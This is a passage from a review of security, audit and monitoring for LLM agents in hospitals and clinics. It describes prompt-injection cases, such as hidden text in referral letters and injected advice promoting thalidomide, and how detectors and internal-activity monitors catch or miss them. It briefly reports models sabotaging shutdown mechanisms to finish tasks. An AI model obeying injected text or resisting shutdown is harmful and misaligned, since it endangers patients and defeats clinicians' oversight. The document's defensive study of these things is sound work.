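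Network rules let each agent contact only the services on its list, and they block and log everything else. For example, development agents may reach the code host GitHub, and operations agents may reach the chat services Slack and Telegram. This prevents an agent from sending data to an attacker's own server, but not from messaging the wrong person through a permitted service. In the heart clinic, an agent allowed to use the hospital's mail server could still send a summary to the wrong family doctor. The lists need upkeep because large services change their network addresses and developers sometimes need temporary exceptions.

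The remaining layer protects the agent's instructions. The framework wraps each incoming message in an envelope that records the sender, channel and time. The model is instructed to trust only the envelope about who is writing, which counters the display-name trick. The framework also labels quoted messages, documents and tool results as untrusted. Under five written rules, the model must, for example, not obey quoted text and ask the user when in doubt. Maiti considers this the most brittle layer because it works only if the model follows the rules. He reports that labelling reduced obedience to injected instructions in the company's tests, but gives no numbers. Ye and colleagues found that style affects a model more than labels do, which is another reason not to rely on this layer. It also takes up staff time whenever an agent stops to ask a question.

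None of the four layers limits which patients' records an agent can read, although Maiti names such limits when he describes the database threat. A clinical agent would need these limits most. Enforcing them requires checking the values in each tool call as well as the choice of tool. In the heart clinic, this check would compare the patient number in a request to open a chart with the number on the referral. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks, which all restricted the tools an agent could use but did not check the values by default.

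*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, built at Duke University, that makes this kind of check. It tests each action an agent proposes against fixed rules, and a connector with minimal permissions carries out only those that pass. The researchers planted five kinds of fault in proposed actions, such as a missing prerequisite or an invented policy number. The prototype caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic patient data and 87.4% of 500 in data from a hospital database. The checks took about a tenth of a second in a process of about 25 seconds. No proposal in the tests passed every check, partly because the test data lacked required forms, so the results do not show how much legitimate work the system would let through. Nobody has yet used it in live care.

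### What the audit found

The company's ninefold setup also includes an audit agent, named Tony, which can log in to all nine machines. It looks for exposed keys, unsafe file permissions, differences between machines and missing instruction rules. Its first audit, on 11 March 2026, produced eight findings of medium or high severity:

| Severity | Finding | Number | Status in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
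| High | Keys in a start-up file (12 on one machine, a model-service key on another) | 2 | Fixed the same day |
| High | File of credentials that other programs could read | 2 | Fixed the same day |
| Medium | Settings files scattered through agents' work folders, some with access tokens | 4 | Open |

All eight were on three machines. The other six had no finding above low severity.

The repair was made the same day the exposed keys were discovered, but if they had been in the files since the company built its first machine image on 3 February, they had already been readable for 36 days. The repair removed the keys from the start-up files but kept backups, which may still contain them. The paper does not report that the company replaced the keys, and anyone who had already copied one could keep using it until it was replaced.

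The audit agent is a risk because an attacker who controlled it could reach every machine. The company restricts the agent's cloud account and records its actions in a log that the agent cannot change. Maiti suggests separating the scanning from the repairs, or using scanners that are not agents. An ordinary program could have made these findings, since it can check who may read a file. Hostile text also cannot redirect such a program.

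### Limits of the evidence

The evidence comes from one company and one author. Maiti is vice president of trust at Commure, a health technology company, and also founded and runs the security firm nFactor Technologies, so he has an interest in showing that the design works.

Most of the design was not yet running, which is a larger problem. According to the paper, the company was still migrating to the sandbox, the credential proxy and the network lists, so the audit does not test these three layers, which are the strongest. The latest machines in service had a firewall, tighter file permissions, a filter on website names, logs of outgoing connections and the written rules for the model. The paper also describes a 90-day deployment, but its three machine images date from 3 February to 9 March, a span of 34 days.

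The claims about coverage are also inconsistent. Maiti claims a defence against all eleven cases in the study by Shapira and colleagues in the abstract, but direct protection in only nine in the main text. One of those nine was helpful cooperation between agents, which needs no defence, so the correct number is eight. Maiti counted the protected cases by matching each one to a layer of the defence, and does not report repeating the attacks against the defended agents.

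An independent team could settle much of this by running the same attacks on a defended and an undefended copy of the system, using invented patients, and reporting the attack success rate for each. It would also count the legitimate tasks the defences blocked. Maiti says the company has released its configurations and a synthetic test fleet, which would make such a test easier.

### What security monitoring must record

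Some attacks will get past the defences, so the company needs logs that show what happened. Its latest machines log network connections. These logs can show that an agent contacted a server and how much data it sent, but not whose record the agent read.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, list 14 classes of threat and the traces that each leaves. They argue that operators should treat successful attacks as a normal condition of use and collect evidence continuously, as security teams already do for ordinary computers. Six examples matter most for a clinic:

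| Threat | What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Inputs, tool results, and the source and version of each retrieved document | Commands in text that should contain only data |
| Access beyond the user's rights | User, query, document returned, access decision | A document the user may not see, or unusually broad searches |
| Mixing of sessions | The session and customer behind each stored answer | An answer from one session appears in another |
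| Sensitive data in an answer | Text before and after privacy filtering | The filter detects a name but does not remove it |
| False entries in memory | Who wrote each entry and which answers used it | A write from an account with no right to make it |
| Misuse of a powerful tool | Tool, values, identity, approval | Odd values, a missing approval, or a junior user behind a senior-level action |

The list is a proposal without an experiment, so it does not show how many attacks such records would expose. The accuracy of automated detectors needs to be tested separately.

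A log with thousands of entries can still be useless if it lacks one field. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a database request logged without the query or the result, so an investigator would know that the agent made a request but not what it asked for. They prove that if a rule depends on a field that no entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent obeyed the rule. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds the model version, instruction templates and settings to the list of fields to record. A health system would need these to investigate old notes that an assistant had drafted.

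### One attempt to open the wrong record

Suppose a letter about Ms A reaches the heart clinic's agent. Hidden text in the letter leads the agent to request the chart of another patient, Mr B, and then to send a message to an outside address. A good log would contain entries like these invented ones:

| Time | Log entry | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | A clerk's account uploads letter 5512 from an outside practice | Where the text came from |
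| 09:14:03 | Task 881 starts: referral of Ms A, with model and instruction versions | Which patient the task concerns |
| 09:14:05 | Letter 5512 enters the model's input | The model received the letter before it acted |
| 09:14:09 | Tool call in task 881: open Mr B's chart | The patient does not match the task |
| 09:14:09 | Access refused: the credential covers only Ms A | Least privilege worked |
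| 09:14:12 | Tool call in task 881: send a message to an address outside the clinic's directory; held for approval | A possible attempt to move data out |

The agent opens charts all day, so a log entry with only "chart opened" would look normal. A mismatch between the patient in the tool call and the patient in the task triggers the alarm. An ordinary program can check every call for this mismatch without interpreting the letter, as long as the log includes both patient numbers.

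The mismatch alone does not prove an attack. To decide, a reviewer can read the stored letter, which contains either text aimed at the agent or an ambiguous name. The request could also be legitimate, for instance if the letter mentions that Ms A's brother attends the clinic with an inherited heart disease. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off, in which strict detection blocks legitimate work and lenient detection lets attacks through. The clinic can be strict about charts, because a wrong refusal only means asking the cardiologist a question.

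If the agent's credential covered every chart, the log would show permitted access instead of a refusal. To show that a clerk with no right to open charts had started a task that opened one, the log would have to record the clerk's identity at every step, not just the agent's account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists this chain of identities among the fields to log, along with the task's purpose, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the decision to allow or refuse the call.

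Such a detailed log contains PHI and can itself leak. The clinic can keep the letter in the EHR and log only the letter's number and a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the letter. It should also record who reads the log. HIPAA separately requires audit controls. Checking clinical quality requires other records, such as the correct dose.

The agent must not be able to edit the log. One method stores in each entry a fingerprint of the previous entry, so that later changes can be detected. Nian and colleagues found that checking actions before they run and keeping such records added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Wu and colleagues warn that an administrator could still cut off the end of the log or replace all of it, so they want the hospital to regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party.

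### The stop-switch dilemma

If several letters produce the same pattern, the security staff will want to stop the agent. But stopping it also stops the reading of referrals, and one of the waiting letters may concern a patient who needs treatment that day. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) compares this problem with shutting down a chemical plant, which operators do in a fixed order because an abrupt halt can cause the release it was meant to prevent. The EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk AI system "in a safe state", but Perez points out that the law does not settle what counts as safe or who may give the order. For the heart clinic, a safe state would mean that no reply is half sent, every suspect draft carries a warning, and a named person has the list of unread letters.

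The clinic can also stop the agent in stages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends slowing, pausing, isolating and finally terminating an agent, at thresholds the deploying organisation sets according to the severity of the problem. After one refused request, the clinic might hold only that letter. After several, it might stop the agent from sending messages but let it continue drafting. If data had left the clinic, it would revoke all the agent's credentials. The prototype by Wu and colleagues includes a similar "circuit breaker", which reduces what the agent may do alone and sends the remaining tasks to staff.

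After a partial stop, a manipulated agent can still mislead the cardiologist who reads its drafts. A partial stop suits an agent that makes forbidden requests but still drafts correctly. If the drafts are in doubt, the agent should stop producing them. *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows* likewise recommends that a failing system switch to a mode that keeps people in control instead of continuing to give misleading output.

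The switch has to work outside the model. In experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent did the opposite and shut itself down on the orders of the impostor with the owner's display name. An attacker could interrupt care this way. Revoking a credential avoids both problems if only authorised staff can do it. In Maiti's design, closing the credential proxy would immediately cut the agent off from outside services, regardless of the model's later output.

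The clinic also has to decide in advance who may use the switch. Security staff can see the suspicious tool calls, but the cardiologist on duty knows which patients cannot wait. One workable rule would let either pause the agent immediately but require both to agree on a longer shutdown. Stopping the agent does not undo its earlier actions, so staff must then use the log to find and correct the drafts and messages from the suspect period.

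### Returning to manual work

In bench tests by Wu and colleagues, the emergency switch acted in 0.13 milliseconds, but replacing the agent's work takes much longer. If a clinic receives 1,000 letters a month, or about 50 each working day, and a person needs ten minutes for each, stopping the agent adds more than eight hours of work a day. The clinic may have given that person other duties when it introduced the agent.

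Evidence on manual fallback comes from other hospital software. In interviews for *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems*, staff described waiting when a system was down, then writing on paper and entering their notes into the system after their shift. The heart clinic would be better off if the agent alone stopped, because staff could still use the EHR. If the EHR failed too, they would have to copy their notes in later, which could introduce errors such as a wrong dose or patient.

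Some work cannot wait until the system is working again. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* notes that fertility treatment depends on exact timing and that a cloud outage forces clinics back to manual methods. It recommends a written manual procedure for every task that uses AI. The heart clinic's procedure would name the person who sorts the letters by urgency, the form they use and the doctor they call about an urgent case. Staff need to practise it while the agent is working. The clinic also needs an alarm for unread letters, since staff could otherwise mistake a stopped agent for a day with few letters.

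The procedure should say when the agent may return. Perez examined 40 laws and other AI governance documents and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when to resume. Before the agent returns, the clinic could require staff to find the hostile letter, close the gap it used, and retest the agent with that letter and a set of ordinary ones. For the first few days after it returns, the agent could draft without access to live orders or messages while staff continued to process the letters themselves and compared the results.

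## Tests of attacks and detectors on medical language models

Before a clinic tests an agent, it has to decide which attacks to try first and how to judge the results. Security teams usually list the threats, rank them by their own judgement of how easily an attacker could carry them out, and then try the highest-ranked ones on the system. These tests measure how often each attack succeeds. Mindgard's work on Doctronic's chatbot showed that some attacks were possible, but not how often they succeed.

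### Ranking threats with an attack–defence tree

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, rank threats to a system while it is still being designed. Their example is an assistant that answers patients and clinicians, reads the EHR and calls outside tools such as a translator. They draw an attack–defence tree for each of three possible attacker goals: interfering with medical care, leaking records, or cutting off access to records. Each tree has the goal at the top and the steps that lead to it below, with each defence attached to the step it makes harder.

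Each step receives an exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams already use to rank software flaws:

E = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

The factors are largest when an attacker can work over the network, under ordinary conditions, without an account or help from a user, which gives E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi copy the factors for each step from a published software flaw that resembles it. They use the highest score when an attacker can choose between steps, because the attacker will pick the easiest, and the lowest when the attacker needs every step, because the hardest one determines the difficulty.

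The attack tree for interfering with care has a branch for prompt injection. The attacker first gains control of the model's input in one of five ways, then delivers the injected text.

| Way in | Score | Defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a user's device | 3.89 | Tie each session to a known device | 1.62 |
| Steal a user's login | 2.84 | Multi-factor login and short sessions | 0.71 |
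| Misuse one's own account | 2.84 | Restrict what each role may do | 1.23 |
| Intercept web traffic | 2.22 | Stricter encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 |
| Steal an access key | 2.07 | Narrow what each key allows | 0.90 |

Without defences, the easiest way in and delivery both score 3.89, so the whole attack path does too. Adding a fixed 3.60 for the harm and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10. Protecting only the device lowers the total just to 6.5, because an attacker can still steal a login. Protecting all five ways in lowers it to 5.3. If the developers instead clean up the model's input and keep instructions and data in separate fields, the total is 5.9.

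Adding human approval to the five defences leaves the total at 5.3, because getting in is already as hard as the delivery step that approval protects. Logs and alerts never lower the score, so a hospital that chose defences only by their effect on it would buy no monitoring. The score measures the effort needed for one successful attack, while monitoring mainly limits the damage afterwards. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge this and treat monitoring as a separate benefit.

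The branch also fits the heart clinic poorly. A stranger who sends a referral letter needs none of the five ways in, so defences against those do not help and only the delivery step counts. Calculated the same way, the clinic's score would be 7.5 without defences, 5.9 with the input measures and 5.3 with human approval as well, so the cardiologist's signature does lower the score for hostile letters.

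Before any defences are applied, 13 of the 15 branches in the three trees score exactly 7.5, so the method is better at comparing defences within a branch than at identifying the worst threat. Nagaraja and Bahsi did not attack a working assistant, so the scores still need to be checked against experiments.

### Injected medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed trial, tested three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) on 12 patient cases written for the trial. Each model went through each case three times with injected text and three times without, for a total of 216 dialogues. The injected text either promoted a product in terms suited to the patient or cited invented research.

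The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 attacked dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 dialogues without an attack. Two turns later, 75 of the attacked dialogues still contained it. In one case the attack promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend it all three times, while the other two models always did.

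In October 2025 the researchers repeated the thalidomide case on three leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four. Five runs per model give only a rough idea of the rate, and developers have since released newer models.

The attack software changed the patient's message before it reached the model, as a malicious browser extension could, and no clinician read the answers. These conditions are closer to those of a public chatbot than to those of the heart clinic, where a cardiologist signs the orders.

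### Attack success and clinical harm

The trial's overall success rate counts red ginseng for a patient with diabetes the same as thalidomide in pregnancy. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), the Medical Prompt Injection Benchmark, instead grades the severity of the outcome. Its 9,697 items are built from two public sets of medical questions. The attack is in the user's question in 644 items and in a document supplied to the model in 582. The rest are harmless or borderline questions, which test whether a defence also blocks ordinary use.

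A second language model, the judge, grades each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (catastrophic). The benchmark's attack success rate is the share of attacks graded 2 or higher, and its clinical harm event rate is the share graded 3 or higher. Both rates therefore measure severity and do not directly measure whether the model obeyed the injected instruction.

One study tested 13 downloadable models on 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks. Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had the same success rate on indirect attacks, 38 of 64. But only one outcome was serious for Qwen, compared with 24 for Llama. A hospital that compared only these success rates would have considered the two models equally safe.

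A defence can also reduce successful attacks without reducing serious outcomes. When the researchers instructed Qwen-2.5-32B to put its standing rules above the supplied documents, successful attacks fell from 38 to 29. Serious outcomes rose from one to two, which could be chance.

The absolute rates depend heavily on the judge. For direct attacks on Llama-3.1-70B, the main judge graded as serious 72% of the answers it could score, compared with 21% for a second judge and none for a third. The main judge returned unreadable verdicts in about 27% of all cases, and the benchmark counts these as harmful. For Meditron-7B, a model trained on medical text, the main results count 66 of 67 direct attacks as serious. The published rates imply that the judge gave readable verdicts on only eight of the 67 answers and graded seven of those eight as serious. The gap between Qwen and Llama on indirect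 attacks is more reliable, because unreadable verdicts account for only two of Llama's 24 serious outcomes.

In July 2026 the researchers added a small test of newer models. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no serious outcomes in 64 indirect attacks, but in 67 direct attacks GPT-5.5 had 42 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had 47. The judge labelled 52 of GPT-5.5's answers to the indirect attacks as refusals and 26 as successful attacks, so at least 14 answers received both labels. A refusal can harm a patient who needs advice, but it is a different failure from repeating a false guideline. A hospital that uses such a judge should have clinicians grade a sample of the same answers.

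Each indirect test also starts with the poisoned document already in the model's input. In a real system, an attacker would first have to get the document retrieved. If that happened in one of every 100 relevant searches, Llama's rate of serious outcomes would fall from 37.5% of tests to about 0.4% of those searches.

### Attacks that survive a safer design

The benchmark's models only answer questions, whereas Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, attacked agents that use tools to write hospital reports, including reports on suspected Covid-19. In the original application, a single agent had every tool, and users could alter its instructions in their browsers. Kearns divided the work among four agents, had the server assemble their instructions, and gave each agent a list of permitted tools. He also added a detector that compared incoming requests with known attack patterns.

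He ran 500 attacks on five small commercial models, using synthetic patient records. Attacks through the browser had succeeded in 59 of 100 trials on the original design, and the move to the server removed that route. Attacks hidden in reference records fell from 31 to 10 successes in 100, and those in free-text patient fields from 42 to 25. Kearns later sorted the attacks on these two remaining routes by their goal:

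| Attacker's goal | Trials per design | Successes, original | Successes, redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the reported diagnosis | 80 | 47 | 32 |
| Disclose records or hidden instructions | 70 | 9 | 3 |
| Misuse a tool | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Replace the report's text | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| All goals | 200 | 73 | 35 |

The redesign more than halved the number of successful attacks, and no patient record leaked. But 32 of the 35 attacks that still succeeded changed the diagnosis. When the false text was in a patient field, the redesign made almost no difference: attacks succeeded in 22 of 30 trials, compared with 23 before. The most persistent attacks looked like ordinary clinical notes. An agent can write a wrong diagnosis without a forbidden tool or extra record, so isolation and restricted credentials cannot prevent it.

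The detector contributed little, stopping at most six of the 43 attacks that worked on the original design and failed on the new one. The list of permitted tools stopped another six, in which the model still tried to make the forbidden call and the software blocked it. Kearns could not attribute the other 31 failures to any single control.

He proposes that an ordinary program copy the X-ray classifier's result into the report after the language model has finished, so that injected text cannot change that result. He did not test this. It would protect values from a trusted instrument or database, but not judgements based on free text, such as whether a patient has had a bleed.

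The safer design also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%, measured over 400 ordinary runs of each design, but it added between 5 and 72 seconds to the typical time per report, depending on the model and the type of report. Kearns scored all the attacks himself and knew which design he was scoring. Unlike a real attacker, he did not adapt the attacks to the new defences.

### Looking for attacks inside the model

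A report with a false diagnosis can read like any other, so checking the text alone may miss the attack. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of an attack in the model's internal activity. They used a verbaliser, a program that turns the numbers inside a language model into sentences. Its developers trained it together with a second program that reconstructed the numbers from those sentences. This training rewarded the verbaliser for descriptions that preserved information.

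A separate judge model then checked either these descriptions or the model's answer for signs of an attack. The judge never saw the original letter, so the injected text could not reach it directly. The test used 50 de-identified discharge letters and 19 medical images. One attack made the model leave illnesses out of a summary, and the other made it quietly favour a particular drug. Each was disguised as either a style guide or a system instruction. The table gives the number of cases flagged out of 50 letters.

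| Task and attack | Gemma-3-27B, internal activity | Gemma-3-27B, answer | Llama-3.3-70B, internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, false style guide | 49 | 2 | 49 |
| Summary, forged instruction | 45 | 1 | 50 |
| Summary, no attack | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Drug advice, false style guide | 39 | 12 | 17 |
| Drug advice, forged instruction | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| Drug advice, no attack | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The model's internal activity revealed nearly all the attacks on summaries, but its answers revealed almost none. Two doctors who read a sample of the answers also flagged almost none of the attacked summaries. A clinician checking a summary therefore needs to compare it with the original letter, because the summary alone doesn't show that an illness has been left out.

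The monitor was weakest against the most effective attack, the forged instruction. This attack made Gemma recommend the chosen drug in all 50 cases, and the monitor flagged seven of them. For Llama, the monitor flagged six cases with this attack and six without any attack, so its flags did not help detect the attack.

Hauke and colleagues also gave Gemma 20 plainly harmful requests, and it refused 14. For 11 of those 14, the descriptions mentioned a safety concern while the model was still processing the request. They did so for none of 20 harmless requests. The same concern also appeared for the six harmful requests that Gemma answered, so a monitor could use it as an early warning but not to predict whether the model will refuse.

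This kind of monitoring requires access to the model's internal activity, so a hospital would usually have to run a downloadable model. It also takes a lot of computation because the verbaliser must describe the activity behind every small piece of the answer. The judge's instructions described the types of attack in the test, and nobody has yet tried attacks designed to evade the monitor. The experiment also did not cover harmful retraining of a model, which *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines alongside prompt injection.

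### Safety by withholding answers

*Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk* (Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran, 2026) tested a supervisor that applies 15 fixed rules to a model's output. One rule requires the patient number in a tool call to match the current patient, and another forbids diagnoses and treatment recommendations in messages to patients. The supervisor can deliver an answer, ask the model to repair it, block it or send it to a clinician. If the supervisor blocks an answer or sends it to a clinician, the user sees only a message to consult a health care provider.

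The team tried five models on 200 invented scenarios, spread evenly over eight kinds of danger. These are the results for the version of the supervisor that they recommend:

| Model | Rule violations without supervisor | Violations reaching the user | Answers delivered | Violations with no clinician to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 2.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
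| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 99.5% | 1.0% |

The supervisor withheld 97 of Qwen's 200 answers and only three of Claude's. Qwen looks almost as safe as Claude when only the violations that reach the user are counted. That measure does not account for withheld answers, so a useless supervisor that withheld everything would get a perfect score.

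If the heart clinic saw the same shares in 1,000 letters a month, staff would handle 485 letters themselves with Qwen and 15 with Claude. At ten minutes each, that is about 81 hours a month with Qwen and 2.5 with Claude. Real letters would probably trigger fewer rules than scenarios written to be dangerous, but the clinic still needs to know this workload before it chooses a model. A vendor that reports a low violation rate should also report how many answers its system withheld and how long clinicians spent on them.

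An answer can also be wrong without breaking any rule. The team ran Llama 3.1 70B on 2,935 scenarios drawn from 645 real encounters at three hospitals. The supervisor delivered 98% of the answers, and none of these broke a rule. One emergency physician reviewed 50 outputs without knowing the supervisor's decisions. Of the 30 delivered answers, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them catastrophic. The errors included a misread laboratory result and a missed neurological emergency. None of the 20 withheld cases was harmful, but all lacked critical information because the user received only the standard message.

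One reviewer judged 30 delivered answers, so the true share of harmful ones could plausibly be between 7% and 34%. Even 7% is well above the rule check's result of zero. A hospital therefore needs clinicians to review a sample of delivered answers as well as the withheld ones.

### Why most alerts are false

A detector that works well in an experiment can still overwhelm a hospital with false alarms, because malicious documents are probably rare. Suppose a hospital receives 100,000 documents a month, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On average, it would produce these results:

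| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |
| Total | 1,009.4 | 98,990.6 | 100,000 |

Only 9.5 of about 1,009 alerts are real, or roughly one in 106. In a laboratory test where half the documents were malicious, 99% of the same detector's alerts would be real. The share is lower in the hospital because it has far more harmless documents that can set off the detector for each malicious one.

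Reducing false alarms therefore matters more here than catching the last few attacks. A detector that caught every malicious document would find only one more attack every two months on average. If the false-alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the hospital would get about 110 alerts a month, and one in 12 would be real.

Small experiments cannot establish such low rates. As with Doctronic's renewals, showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless documents in a row without a false alarm. Hauke and colleagues had 50 clean letters for each task. At the false-alarm rates they measured using the models' internal activity, 100,000 documents a month would produce about 2,000 false alerts with Gemma and 6,000 to 12,000 with Llama.

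### Staffing and layered checks

With 21 working days in a month, 1,009 alerts come to about 48 a day. If each takes five minutes to review, staff spend 84 hours a month on them, which is about half of a full-time job and nearly nine hours for each attack found. After a hundred false alarms, staff may also begin to dismiss alerts without reading them properly. If they dismiss one real alert in five, the detector and the staff together catch 76% of attacks instead of 95%. The hospital can measure how often staff dismiss real alerts by planting test cases.

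A second automatic check of the flagged documents can reduce the workload. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones, staff would see about 59 alerts a month, of which one in seven is real, and the review would take about five hours. However, the two checks together would catch only about 86% of attacks, missing one more a month than the first check alone.

This calculation assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. Two detectors that look for similar wording would probably both pass an attack that reads like an ordinary clinical note. A second check that looks at the agent's actions is better. For example, a request for another patient's chart soon after a flagged letter should go to the top of the queue.

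The attacks that survived Kearns's redesign would rarely trigger such a check, because a false diagnosis or dose requires no unusual tool call. To catch them, a program or a clinician has to compare the draft with the chart and the original letter. If there is no time to compare every draft, the clinic can start with those involving the most dangerous drugs and the most urgent diagnoses.

The clinic could pass flagged letters to a component that extracts only a few fixed details, so that work can begin without a person reading each one first. A false alarm would then cause some inconvenience but take little staff time. The agent's ordinary limits on tools and records should stay in place for all letters, because the detector will still miss about one malicious document every two months.

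## Routine monitoring in hospitals and clinics

A hospital's language model makes mistakes even when nobody attacks it. Routine monitoring has to measure how often this happens, whether staff act on the mistakes, and whether the mistakes harm patients. The best published evidence comes from tools that inform clinicians but cannot order anything. An assistant in a Brussels hospital is an agent with very narrow powers, because it searches the medical literature through tool calls, while a tool in Kenyan clinics only returns advice. Agents that draft orders need the same measurements, but staff have less time to catch their errors.

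### An assistant on a hospital's own server

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a language model built into the EHR at the Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. A doctor opens a chat window inside a patient's record and asks a question. The software gives the model the patient's allergies, medicines and chronic conditions, along with up to 20 clinical documents. The doctor can add recent letters from other Brussels providers. Each answer lists its sources so the doctor can check them. The EHR issues an access token for that user and that patient, so the assistant can read only what the doctor is allowed to open.

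The model, Qwen3-235B, runs on a $400,000 server that the hospital also uses for coding and research. Griot and colleagues estimate that a smaller model, good enough for searching and summarising, could run on hardware costing less than $50,000. Patient data stay inside the hospital, and the model changes only when the hospital changes it.

In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen used it daily and five stopped using it after trying it. They mostly asked for summaries (29.5%), facts from the record (29.2%) and possible diagnoses (25.1%). The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations, and just over half used it at least weekly.

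Staff follow usage, response times and technical errors on a dashboard. They judge the quality of the answers largely by users' ratings. In the pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 of them positively and 22 negatively. Even if all 47 ratings were correct, the number of poor answers could be anywhere from 22 to 790. One physician approved an answer while noting that it had misreported an eye operation, so not all the ratings were correct.

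Ratings are more useful for finding causes. Omissions were the most common reason for a negative rating, and one complaint led the team to pathology results that the software had not indexed properly. The only reported hallucination (a statement the model invented) was that a patient was being considered for palliative care. The record did not mention this, but the physician said it was true.

Feedback became even rarer once the assistant was in routine use, so Griot and colleagues recommend adding automatic signals, such as the time until a user's next question. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) likewise says that complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own. It says the developer should monitor drift and technical stability, and the adopting organisation should monitor safety in daily work. The Brussels hospital has to do both because it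 built the product itself.

The Brussels study did not measure patient outcomes or systematically check the answers. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), about a similar tool at Duke University's hospitals, also excluded outcomes and repeat accuracy tests. Heavy use shows that clinicians find a tool convenient, but its answers may still often be wrong.

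### From advice to outcome in Kenya

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and can diagnose and prescribe, see most patients. Their record software includes AI Consult, which sends the visit notes, without names, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a joint study by Penda and OpenAI, describes it as a safety net for catching clinicians' errors. In the first version, the clinician pressed a button and chose one of four kinds of response. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, the fourth kind was the only change made between July and September 2024.

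Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 visits from those months. The physicians found harmful advice in 115 visits and rated it a major concern in 37 and a minor one in 78. The advice involved inappropriate medicines in 54 cases and missed a critical possible diagnosis in 37. It reached the final notes in 67 cases, with clinicians adopting it fully in 25 and partly in 42. Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and found no resulting injury.

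The tool also prevented errors. In 547 visits, the clinicians' notes contained a safety concern before the tool gave any advice. The study's abstract reports that the tool fully mitigated the existing risk in 118 visits, but according to the detailed results, it fully mitigated the risk in 67 of these and partly mitigated it in 51. In another 362 visits, the tool gave helpful advice but the clinician continued with the risky plan.

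Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to follow harmful advice (67 of 115, or 58%) than helpful advice (118 of 547, or 22%). This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Their audit found that most of the major cases were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. Such advice can count as followed when the clinician changes nothing, whereas helpful advice counts only when the clinician changes the notes. The numbers also depend on the reviewers, because one of the 30 physicians recruited contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns.

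*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial. It assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial used version 2.0, which checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Research assistants telephoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Physicians who did not know which group a patient was in then judged whether treatment had failed, for example because the patient returned with the same symptoms or needed emergency care.

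Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). A large harm is therefore unlikely, but the tool may have a modest benefit or no effect. There were 14 hospital admissions or deaths with the tool and 17 without it. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

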